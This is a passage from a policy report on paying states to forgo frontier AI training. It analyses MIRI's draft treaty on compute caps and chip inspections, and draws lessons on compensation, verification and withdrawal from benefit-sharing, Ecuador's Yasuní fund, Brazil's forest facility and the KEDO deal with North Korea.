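Inspectors can make verification manageable by tracking an ingredient that the forbidden activity needs. The IAEA does this with nuclear material. Scher and colleagues would do it with AI chips, which are expensive and specialised, are made in few factories, and are needed by the thousands for frontier training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they would limit the amount of computation instead.

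### What MIRI's draft would check

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations without asking permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a government must notify a Coalition Technical Body in advance and give the body's staff access to the code and the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

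The draft bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations, though the technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The ban would immediately affect existing practice, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

A lower cap of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop people from running those models, but think one could stop people from modifying them heavily.

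To enforce these limits, the draft controls where the chips are. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so this threshold affects almost no private individuals.

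Suppose Country P has 2,000 H100s in a government data centre and 64 in a university laboratory. It would have to find and register both clusters within 120 days. The government's chips could stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor the building. The university might have to move its chips to a larger centre, and its researchers would then use them over the internet. Country P would have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

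Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. They could measure the building's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check whether the results match. Training a new model requires much faster communication between chips than running an existing one, so the technical body could require slow connections that allow ordinary AI services but not large training runs. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

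New chips would come under supervision at the factory. Chips that people already own are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

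Their timetable reflects this. They expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day and 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of 16 only by the second year. The 120-day deadline in the treaty text is therefore stricter than they expect governments to achieve.

A government that suspects cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues take the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own council votes against it.

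The draft makes up for some of this by having the United States and China run their own intelligence efforts, with access to everything the technical body learns. Country P would have no vote on the Council and no guarantee of seeing the same information, even though other countries' compliance is part of what it is being offered.

The limits on research would be the hardest to verify. They cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, training spread over scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. However, they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and that intelligence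 agencies would be less likely to notice this. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers legal protection and asylum.

### How long sixteen chips need

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in relation to the training thresholds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62,500,000 seconds, or about 2 years

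Scher and colleagues get almost the same result. They assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed, but achieve only half that speed in practice.

The largest cluster a group could own without declaring it would thus reach the monitored range in a week. It would have to run nonstop for two years to reach the ban threshold, so inspectors would have that long to find it.

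The margin is much smaller for someone who starts from an existing model. The limit on further training is 10²³ operations, which 16 chips would reach in about 72 days. A group could therefore download a strong open model and break the agreement with equipment it never had to declare, if the model fitted into the chips' memory. A government could also hide ten clusters of 16 chips and link them, which would cut the two years to ten weeks even for a new model. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would first have to find the clusters.

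Better algorithms shrink the margin further. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. The table applies that trend to a model that would need 10²⁴ operations on the day the agreement took effect.

| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 chips |
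|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, anyone with 16 chips could train a model in nine days that is as capable as the ones the ban was meant to prevent. The run would not break the ban, because it would use just enough computation to require approval.

To keep the two-year margin, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit would then cover a handful of home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers and are not sure that governments could.

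Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce two years to about 100 days, perhaps with little warning.

This is why they would restrict research as well as chips. The restrictions would presumably slow the trend, which dates from years when thousands of people worked openly on better algorithms, but nobody knows by how much. The head of the technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree. That power would help against progress the technical body knew about, but not against a discovery that its finder kept secret.

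### What a missed breach costs

If the drug company hides a year of sales, Country P loses $500,000. If an auditor finds the fraud three years later, Country P can recover the money with interest. Country P can also deter fraud without catching most of it. If auditors have a one-in-five chance of finding the hidden sales, a total penalty of more than $2.5 million makes hiding them unprofitable on average. Weak monitoring is tolerable in ABS as long as the penalties are large and the provider can collect them.

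An AI bargain can't rely on recovery after a violation. Once a developer has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the weights to another country within hours, and a fine won't get every copy deleted. If the model were the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear, there might be nobody left to impose the fine. Monitoring therefore has to catch the project before it finishes, whereas a royalty audit would do well to discover a violation a month later.

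None of the AI proposals discussed here specifies what chance of detection would be good enough, so what follows is inference. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden cluster. They would have a 92% chance of finding a two-year project before it finished. One year of algorithmic progress would shorten the project to eight months and reduce their chance to 57%. After two years of progress, it would be 24% with the same inspection effort. A treaty should therefore base its detection target on how long a breach takes, and revise it when that time changes.

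How much it is worth spending on monitoring depends on how likely a breach is and how much damage it would do. It makes sense for a provider to spend up to $25,000 to remove a 5% chance of losing $500,000. By the same reasoning, it would be worth spending up to $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but a government that thinks the disaster is a thousand times less likely would spend at most $10 million. Negotiators who disagree about inspections may therefore disagree about the size of the risk.

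More sensitive monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, of which two are cheating, with a method that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. They will flag about 22 sites, about 20 of them honest. A company wrongly suspected under ABS has to find some paperwork, but a state wrongly suspected under MIRI's draft could face sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on its data centres.

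An alarm should therefore lead to a closer inspection before any penalty. Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. This is quick enough for a large cluster that has not yet started training, but 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. For clusters of that size, inspectors would already have to be on site.

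### Timing the payments

The bark contract delays payment because the drug takes a long time to earn money. Forbearance brings in no revenue that could trigger payment, so the safest trigger is a successful inspection period.

Suppose the frontier AI state pays Country P its $10 million every January for the year ahead. Country P could take the money, begin an eight-month project in February and finish it before the next payment was due. If the frontier AI state instead paid $2.5 million at the end of each quarter, after inspectors had reported, it could stop paying within three months. Payments should also stop if Country P refuses access to an inspector, because an inspector who is kept out of a site can't tell whether it contains a forbidden cluster.

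The supplier could also hold back part of each payment in case a breach came to light later. If it kept a fifth of each payment for two years, Country P would always have about $4 million at stake. But Country P might fear that the supplier would find an excuse to keep the money. A neutral bank could hold the money instead and release it when the inspection body reported.

These arrangements would do little to deter a determined government. Country P's national model was worth a net $150 million to its economy, far more than the country would lose in withheld payments over several years. Payments give a government a reason to keep cooperating with inspectors. To stop one that has decided to cheat, the other parties would need to control its supply of chips or threaten sanctions.

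### Leaving the agreement

A country can leave the Nagoya Protocol with a year's notice, but leaving changes little for the bark agreement. The company's contract with Country P still holds, and the company still owes the royalty.

MIRI's draft also requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and a state may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Notice alone would not protect the other states if the departing state kept enough chips to complete a forbidden run in a day or two, so the draft requires it to give up its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment during the year, or disable them permanently. After it has left, the others may still act against it if they find credible evidence of work towards superintelligence.

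Those terms partly address O'Keefe's warning that a recipient could walk away with its compute, though a departing state could still keep copies of any model weights. The terms would be much easier to enforce against Country P than against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest stronger devices for parties that want them, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

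A shorter notice period may suit a different danger, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for this case, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined.

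Scher and colleagues want time to make a departing state harmless, while Finke wants members to be able to respond to an outsider. The choice of notice period depends on whether members can see what outsiders are building. Finke's scenario assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent it, so good monitoring of chips worldwide would weaken the case for leaving quickly. A short notice period has another drawback if Country P is receiving payments, because Country P could collect them until shortly before it resumed training.

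The parties must also decide how the restrictions end if they succeed. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. If the parties then raised the training limit, Country P would be giving up less, so they should agree in advance whether its payments would fall.

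### Checking that the benefits arrive

Country P has as much reason to check its supplier as the supplier has to check Country P. ABS offers little help here, even though its purpose is to share benefits. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, only 23 countries gave figures for the benefits they had received. Many others had no system for tracking benefits, and some treated the figures as confidential. The Convention's estimate of $53 million since the Protocol took effect is an average of the highest and lowest readings of what governments reported. It is close to the total that Van Vooren and Gevrenova counted.

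Some countries do better. Peru and South Africa require annual reports on how parties are carrying out their contracts, and Costa Rica has an online platform that tracks money as well as other benefits. Some benefits are also much easier to check than a promise of scientific cooperation. An Ethiopian agreement over a type of sandalwood paid for the electricity that pumps water to one village day and night, and anyone there can tell whether the pump is working.

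MIRI's draft has detailed provisions for checking chips, training and research, but none for checking that members get the AI infrastructure meant to attract them. Country P could complain about how others were implementing the agreement, but the Executive Council would settle the dispute, and its first members would be the most likely suppliers. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, which is a long wait for a country that hasn't received the computing power it was promised.

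If the treaty named the amount and date of each benefit, as ABS contracts do, Country P could check a payment from its bank statement and computing time from its usage records. Hosted access would be harder to check, because a supplier could provide a slower or weaker model than promised. Country P could run the same few hundred test questions every month through its own account and an ordinary commercial one, and compare the answers.

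An independent body could then publish its findings on deliveries alongside the inspection results. To give those findings consequences, the supplier could deposit a year's benefits in advance, in money, and Country P could draw on the deposit whenever a delivery failed. If the deposit ran out, the treaty could relieve Country P of the costs of inspection for a time, and release it from its promise only after a long and proven failure to deliver. If Country P could resume training after the first missed instalment, a budget dispute in Washington could restart the project the payments were meant to prevent.

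## Setting the compensation

A treaty that pays by instalments has to set their size. The bark contract mostly avoids this problem, because Country P and the company can agree on a percentage of sales without forecasting them. A state that promises not to build an AI system has no sales from it to share. Before signing, the state will compare the offer with what it expects to lose, so the parties have to estimate what the system would have been worth.

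### What ABS has paid

Even in ABS, royalties are less common than the theory suggests. In the national reports that the Convention on Biological Diversity analysed in 2026, governments mentioned access fees and other up-front payments most often, followed by research funding. Some had granted commercial permits but were still waiting for a product to reach the market.

The sums are small, and most of the money went to India. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, found that 22 of the 65 reporting countries with ABS laws had received money, about $54 million in total. The other 43 reported zero or left the question blank. Ten of the 23 countries that gave figures to the Convention had received less than $100,000 each.

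| Country | Received | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 years | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 years | $80,000 |

By Van Vooren and Gevrenova's count, these five countries received roughly 92% of the total. In the lucky version of the bark contract, Country P would receive $5.32 million, which happens to be the amount Costa Rica reported from all its contracts combined.

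The true total may be higher than $54 million because some payments go uncounted. South Africa, for example, leaves out what companies pay directly to the people who harvest the plants. But no plausible correction would make the total large for 65 countries over more than eight years.

A percentage can also be so high that nobody agrees to it. Peru asks for 15% of net sales when a product draws on traditional knowledge. Users considered this too much, and Peru's government thinks the rate may be part of why it has had difficulty negotiating agreements. An Ethiopian contract instead combined $50,000 up front, $2,000 a year for a licence and 3.5% of net profits. The up-front payment was the only large sum Ethiopia could count on.

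### The cost of collecting it

Companies appear to spend far more on complying with ABS laws than they pay out under them. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put a large company's compliance costs at between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and in a few cases at more than $10 million. Together, the countries that reported receipts took in only about $6.2 million a year.

Covington advises the companies that pay, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the new DSI mechanism. The estimate comes from the firm's own legal practice, is not backed by published accounts, and supports an argument for simpler rules that would suit the firm's clients. The estimate is still believable, because more than 100 national ABS laws are in force and a company with a large research programme has to trace its material under each law that applies.

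Benefit-sharing also costs governments money. The administrator of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 running it between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the money Brazil reported receiving. That figure excludes the cost of reviewing permits and enforcing the law.

An AI nonproliferation bargain can avoid the expense of tracing products back to their source by paying fixed sums instead of royalties. It would still need inspections, but preventing a disaster justifies a larger inspection budget than recovering a royalty does.

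### The least a state would accept

A government deciding whether to join will compare the agreement with its own AI programme. Let p be the chance that the programme succeeds, V the value of success to the country, and C the cost of the programme. If the government stays out, it can expect to gain pV − C. If it joins, it receives cash, other benefits worth A, such as hosted access, and additional safety worth S. The agreement has to be worth at least as much as the programme:

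cash + A + S ≥ pV − C

The least cash the government would accept is therefore given by:

cash ≥ pV − C − A − S

The figures in the next table are invented and in billions of dollars. V is 500 for every state, which is roughly what a $4 trillion economy would gain over ten years by growing a quarter of a percentage point faster. A is 10 and S is 5.

| State | p | pV | C | A + S | pV − C − A − S | Cash needed |
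|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real prospect | 0.001 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | −34.5 | None |
| Middle power | 0.15 | 75 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Near-frontier state | 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 15 | 135 | 135 |

The formula overstates what the state with no real prospect would pay to join, at $34.5 billion, because it is based on the state otherwise spending $20 billion on a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion. Its government would never make such a bad investment. Its real alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero, and the agreement is worth $15 billion more. It would sign without any cash, provided that the hosted access and additional safety actually arrive, because those are its only benefits from the agreement.

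The middle power would need $20 billion and the near-frontier state $135 billion, so most of the cash would again go to richer countries.

### How the answer moves with the odds

p is the least certain number in the formula. Each percentage point of p adds $5 billion to the price, because V is $500 billion. The next table changes p by five points and holds everything else fixed.

| State | Cash if p is 5 points lower | Cash at the stated p | Cash if p is 5 points higher |
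|---|---|---|---|
| No real prospect | None | None | None |
| Middle power | None | 20 | 45 |
| Near-frontier state | 110 | 135 | 160 |

The change moves the near-frontier state's price by less than a fifth, but for the middle power it either removes the need for cash or more than doubles the amount. The middle power starts to need cash when p, its chance of building a frontier system, passes 11%, and a government can't measure that chance so precisely. If its ministers believe the chance is 20% and the paying state's analysts believe it is 12%, the ministers will ask for $45 billion and the analysts will think $5 billion is enough, even if both are honest.

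The state with no real prospect would need cash only if p rose above 7%, seventy times the stated chance, so an error in p matters little at the bottom of the range. It matters most for the states in the middle, whose decisions to join a treaty are also the hardest to predict.

C includes only money the government has yet to spend. If the near-frontier state had already spent $100 billion of its $150 billion, stopping would save it only $50 billion, and its price would rise from $135 billion to $235 billion. An agreement is therefore much cheaper early in the programme than when it is nearly finished.

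A and S include only what a state would lose by staying out of the treaty. Good free models therefore reduce A, and S excludes any safety the state would enjoy anyway. A negotiator who counts every advantage of the treaty under A and S will offer too little cash.

### What the other side would pay

The formula gives the lowest price a state would accept, but there is also a limit to what the paying state would offer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the paying state thinks a finished system would have a 2% chance of causing it $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $200 billion. The middle power has a 15% chance of finishing a system, so preventing the attempt is worth $30 billion to the paying state. The two could agree on any sum between $20 billion and $30 billion.

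The near-frontier state has a 60% chance, so stopping it is worth $120 billion to the payer. The state needs $135 billion, so no cash deal is possible. But if the payer used export controls on chips to cut p to 40%, the state would accept $35 billion, and stopping it would still be worth up to $80 billion to the payer. A treaty that relied on money alone might therefore stop the less advanced programmes but not the most dangerous ones.

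A change in beliefs about danger could also close the gap. The near-frontier government in the example values the additional safety at only $5 billion. If it came to think that its own programme might cause a disaster and valued the safety at $140 billion, it would join without any cash payment.

The payment might even go to the state leading the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could themselves enforce a treaty's terms, considers whether two rivals, one well ahead, would sign. It finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could still gain by joining, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

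In a simplified version, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if it doesn't. If winning is worth 1.5, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.84 to the leader, so it signs the agreement. If winning is worth 2, racing is worth 1.12, and the leader stays out unless it receives something extra. The paper suggests that the laggard could then offer concessions, whereas under ABS the richer party pays.

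Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and also writes that the incentives to join may depend sensitively on this gap. His analysis assumes that both governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that both expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. S and V in the formula are then both high, so a negotiator can't tell from either assumption alone whether cash is needed.

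### Where the money would come from

Because forbearance generates no revenue, a paying state has to pay the middle power's $20 billion from its own budget. If ten middle powers accept those terms, the total is $200 billion, and taxpayers may doubt that the disaster they are paying to prevent would have happened.

A levy on frontier AI companies is an obvious alternative and resembles an ABS royalty. But its revenue would depend on an industry that the treaty may hold back. Suppose frontier companies would earn $1 trillion a year within five years if development continued, and $400 billion if it stopped at today's level. A 2% levy would raise $20 billion a year in the first case and $8 billion in the second.

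How much this matters depends on whom the treaty binds. If the leaders may keep developing frontier AI, as O'Keefe proposes, the gains keep growing and the leaders can share them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the leaders stop too. Existing systems would still bring in some income, but nobody would earn the much larger gains that superintelligence might have brought, so a promise to share those gains would be worth nothing.

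The leaders also have the highest p, so the formula sets the highest price for them, and no richer country exists to pay it. The United States and China could only compensate each other, mainly by holding back together. That leaves less money for everyone else when the leaders feel they have already sacrificed the most.

A state gains more safety from a treaty that halts the leaders, because their systems are probably the most dangerous. If the middle power valued the additional safety at $25 billion instead of $5 billion, it would need no cash. But it can count this safety under S only if the leaders' halt depends on its signature. A treaty could create that dependence by taking effect only when enough states had joined.

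The compensation budget may go further if benefits are provided in kind. A supplier that already runs a model can serve another country's ministries for less than the service is worth to them, so access worth $10 billion to them might cost it $4 billion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A supplier with that motive might provide access even without a treaty, in which case a state would lose nothing by refusing to sign.

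### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Governments have occasionally tried to pay one another for holding back, and Ecuador offers a clear example. In 2010 its government set up a trust fund with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and asked the rest of the world to help pay for leaving a large oil field untapped beneath Yasuní national park, one of the most biodiverse places on Earth.

Ecuador had a much easier pricing problem than an AI negotiator would, because it knew roughly how much oil it had and the oil had a market price. According to UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013), the crude was worth an estimated $7.2 billion at 2007 prices. The fund aimed to collect half of that, $3.6 billion, by 2023, and Ecuador would bear the rest of the loss.

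By the end of 2012 the fund had received $6.5 million, though its supporters sometimes quoted a much larger figure. In August 2012, for example, the negotiating team told the steering committee that the initiative had mobilised over $117 million. Only $5.45 million of this was in the fund's account. Another $61 million was expected contributions, and about $51 million was technical cooperation that would never pass through the fund.

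President Rafael Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013 and opened the area to drilling. PBS (2013) reported that the field held more than 840 million barrels. The international and national trusts had raised $13.3 million in total, or 0.37% of the goal, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013). UNDP figures reported by Climate Home News show commitments of $52.2 million to the UNDP fund, of which $10.2 million was in the bank. Most of the commitments were probably a debt swap with Italy, worth about $44 million, which would have reached the fund in stages.

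The plan failed mainly because nobody had to pay. Each government could leave the cost to the others and still share in the climate benefit, much as drug companies can keep using sequence data without paying into the Cali Fund. Donors also had reason to doubt Ecuador's promise, since a later president could drill. Ecuador offered certificates that guaranteed repayment, but only to those who gave more than $50,000, and a refund would not have kept the oil in the ground.

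The estimated value of the oil also rose. By the time Correa cancelled the deal, he valued the oil at $18 billion, so the $3.6 billion target was a fifth of what Ecuador was giving up, down from half. Even if the donors had paid in full, the deal would have looked much worse to an Ecuadorian voter in 2013 than in 2007.

### Paying for standing forest

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, is meant to solve the funding problem by investing. Mongabay's *Brazil’s forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025) describes a plan in which governments and other sponsors would put in $25 billion to absorb the first losses and so attract another $100 billion from private investors. The fund would invest the money, mostly in bonds issued by developing countries, and pay forest countries out of the profit.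 The target is $4 a year for each hectare of preserved forest, minus deductions for deforestation and damage that satellites detect.

A country with 10 million hectares would receive $40 million a year, at least $8 million of it for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund has not yet paid the forest countries anything. A year after the launch, sponsors had pledged $7.8 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). By then, the organisers were aiming for $10 billion by the end of 2026 and planned to make the first payments in 2027. Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026) adds that the investment fund still had to be legally established in Luxembourg and open a bank account before it could accept any money.

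Some of the pledges are also conditional. Carvalho and Sousa report in *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions* that Norway, the largest early sponsor, would lend its $3 billion only if other donors provided at least $9.8 billion by 2026, and would supply no more than a fifth of the total. The $7.8 billion seems to include Norway's own pledge, in which case the others have promised about half of what Norway asked for.

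It is too early to call the facility a failure, and its design has an advantage over Ecuador's. Sponsors lend money and expect repayment, so they give up much less than donors do. Its income also comes from investment profits, which continue whether or not anyone cuts down trees, so it is a possible model for a bargain in which forbearance itself produces no income.

But the fund pays its private investors first, then its sponsors, and divides what is left among the countries that kept their forests. In a bad year for bonds, a country could keep every tree standing and receive little. It would be dangerous to treat an AI signatory this way, because a government that has kept its promise and gone unpaid has a good excuse to break it.

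The payment is also the same for every hectare, whatever the land could earn as pasture or soya. Four dollars may be enough for remote forest that nobody was going to clear, but a rancher who can make $60 a year from a hectare will not give it up for $4.

### Reactors and fuel oil for North Korea

The closest precedent for an AI nonproliferation bargain is the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea. The deal promised North Korea two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. It also promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was complete, according to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal.

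By November 2001, North Korea had received about 95% of the oil it was due by the end of that year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it was due 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 in each later year, a total of 3.05 million tons by the end of 2001. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* puts deliveries by that November at over 2.91 million tons. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014) reports that the United States spent $403.7 million through KEDO between 1995 and 2003.

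The deliveries were often late because the United States had promised a set tonnage of oil, but Congress approved the money in dollars, one year at a time. As oil prices rose, the annual cost went from about $30 million to more than $100 million. In *Senate Hearing 105-652*, a U.S. senator complained that KEDO had delivered 152,000 tons of that year's oil and could not buy much more because it still owed $47 million from previous years.

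The reactor project went far worse. It had a budget of $4.6 billion and a target date of 2003, but KEDO signed the main construction contract only in December 1999, and workers poured the first concrete for the main buildings in August 2002. When KEDO ended the project in 2006, it had spent $1.56 billion, about a third of the budget, and North Korea had no working reactor. South Korea had paid $1.13 billion of that, although the United States had made the promise. The plan also left out the power lines North Korea would have needed to use the electricity.

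The deal broke down in October 2002, when North Korea reportedly admitted to a secret uranium programme. KEDO suspended the oil deliveries in November and, as Brookings (2006) describes, adopted an "invisible slowdown" of the reactor work to pressure the North Korean government. In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, then restarted the plutonium reactor it had frozen.

KEDO attributes the end of the project to North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the supply agreement required. North Korea complained that the reactors were years late. Both complaints have substance, but North Korea's secret uranium enrichment broke its word regardless of the delays. The deal kept the plutonium plants shut for about eight years, a considerable return for the money, but it failed to stop uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. An AI treaty that paid states to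 stop very large training runs could fail in the same way if a government turned to smaller runs with better algorithms.

Late delivery cannot have been the whole problem. In 2007 the United States began another exchange with North Korea, offering 200,000 tons of fuel oil in return for freezing and disabling the same plants. It delivered all the oil by December 2008, at a cost of $146 million. North Korea still left the talks in 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, and then tested another nuclear device.

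### Setting the baseline

A baseline is what the parties measure a country's sacrifice against. Forest schemes use two different baselines. WRI, an environmental research organisation, explains that schemes such as REDD+ reward reductions in emissions, whereas Brazil's facility pays for each hectare of forest still standing. Under REDD+, a country that was clearing its forest quickly has the most reductions to sell, and one that never cleared any has very few. Brazil's facility pays both, but may pay too little to get the first country to clear less.

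An AI treaty would involve the same choice. A flat payment to every state without a forbidden system would reach Country P but would be too small to persuade a middle power. The treaty could add a larger payment for stopping a programme, limited to programmes that existed before the talks so that nobody starts one in order to be paid.

The larger payment should depend on things that inspectors can count, such as the chips a state owned and the engineers it employed on a chosen date. A government can claim any value of p, and no one can prove it wrong, but it can't as easily fake chips or a payroll. Paying for each registered chip that a state gives up would reflect its lost prospects only crudely, but the parties could at least agree on the number of chips.

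The baseline will also go out of date. Suppose that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching the forbidden capability by two-thirds each year, so that the C of the state with no real prospect falls from $20 billion to $2.2 billion in two years, and suppose that p rises to 5%. The least it would accept is then:

$25 billion − $2.2 billion − $15 billion = $7.8 billion

A state that joined without compensation would now want almost $8 billion to stay. The poorest states could therefore leave in the third year under a payment schedule that looks generous to the near-frontier states in the first.

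### Paying by the year

Because forbearance has to continue, a single payment of $20 billion at signing would leave the middle power with no financial reason to keep its promise a year later.

Ten annual instalments solve only part of this. At 5% interest, ten payments of $2.59 billion are worth $20 billion at the start. After five of them, the remaining payments are worth only $11.2 billion, while the gain from leaving is still $20 billion if nothing else has changed, so the state would do better to resume its programme. A payment of $1 billion a year with no end date is also worth $20 billion at 5%, and its value does not fall as payments are made. The parties should therefore treat the compensation as an annual rent with no end date.

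Rent depends on the payer still being willing to pay in year twelve, and the American oil deliveries show how unreliable annual votes can be. The payer could instead put $20 billion into a fund that earned 5% and paid out the $1 billion each year. This is as much as a single payment would have been, but the payer keeps the capital and can take it back if the state breaks the agreement. Unlike Brazil's facility, the fund should pay the state that holds back before it pays investors, and keep a reserve for years when the investments do badly.

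Instalments in kind need a schedule that the supplier can meet. North Korea had to halt its plants at once and wait at least nine years for the replacement reactors, with oil deliveries supposed to fill the gap. In an AI treaty, early hosted access could fill the gap while the supplier builds a data centre. The treaty should also pay for the electricity supply and training that the data centre needs to be useful.

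### Reopening the price

Ecuador fixed its target in dollars and the United States fixed its promise in tons, and in both cases the oil then became more valuable. The party that had accepted the fixed figure bore the whole change, and the deal became harder to keep. V, C and p will change in ways nobody can predict while an AI treaty is in force, so the treaty needs a rule for adjusting the payments.

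The rule could tie payments to published figures, such as the price of computing and the size of the signatory's economy, with a cap on how much they could change in a year. A review every three years could correct the formula. Payments should be able to fall as well as rise, for example if the parties relaxed the limits on AI.

Each review also gives both sides a chance to demand more. In October 1998, after a North Korean missile test, the US government restored funding for the fuel oil only on new conditions, including curbs on North Korea's missiles and progress in its talks with South Korea. North Korea threatened to scrap the agreement when deliveries fell behind. To limit this pressure, a treaty could let a review change the amounts but not the promise itself, and keep the old rate in force until the parties agreed on a new one. Late talks would then not interrupt either side's payments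 or protection.

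## Choosing which benefit-sharing lessons to carry over

A negotiator who gives up on royalties still has to work out when an AI agreement takes effect, who signs it, who pays, and whether recipients can use what they get. ABS negotiators have struggled with these questions for three decades, and some of what they learned also applies to payment for forbearance. The clauses suggested below illustrate how each lesson might look in a treaty, but no existing text contains them.

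### Settle benefits and duties together

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement but left the hardest part, the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), for later. The annex has to settle how countries will share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and who will get the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), warns that the Agreement will not open for signature without the annex.

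Negotiators did not have the PABS annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2026, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that they asked for up to another year. After a ninth session in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports progress on benefit-sharing within a legally binding system, with three more sessions due between January and March.

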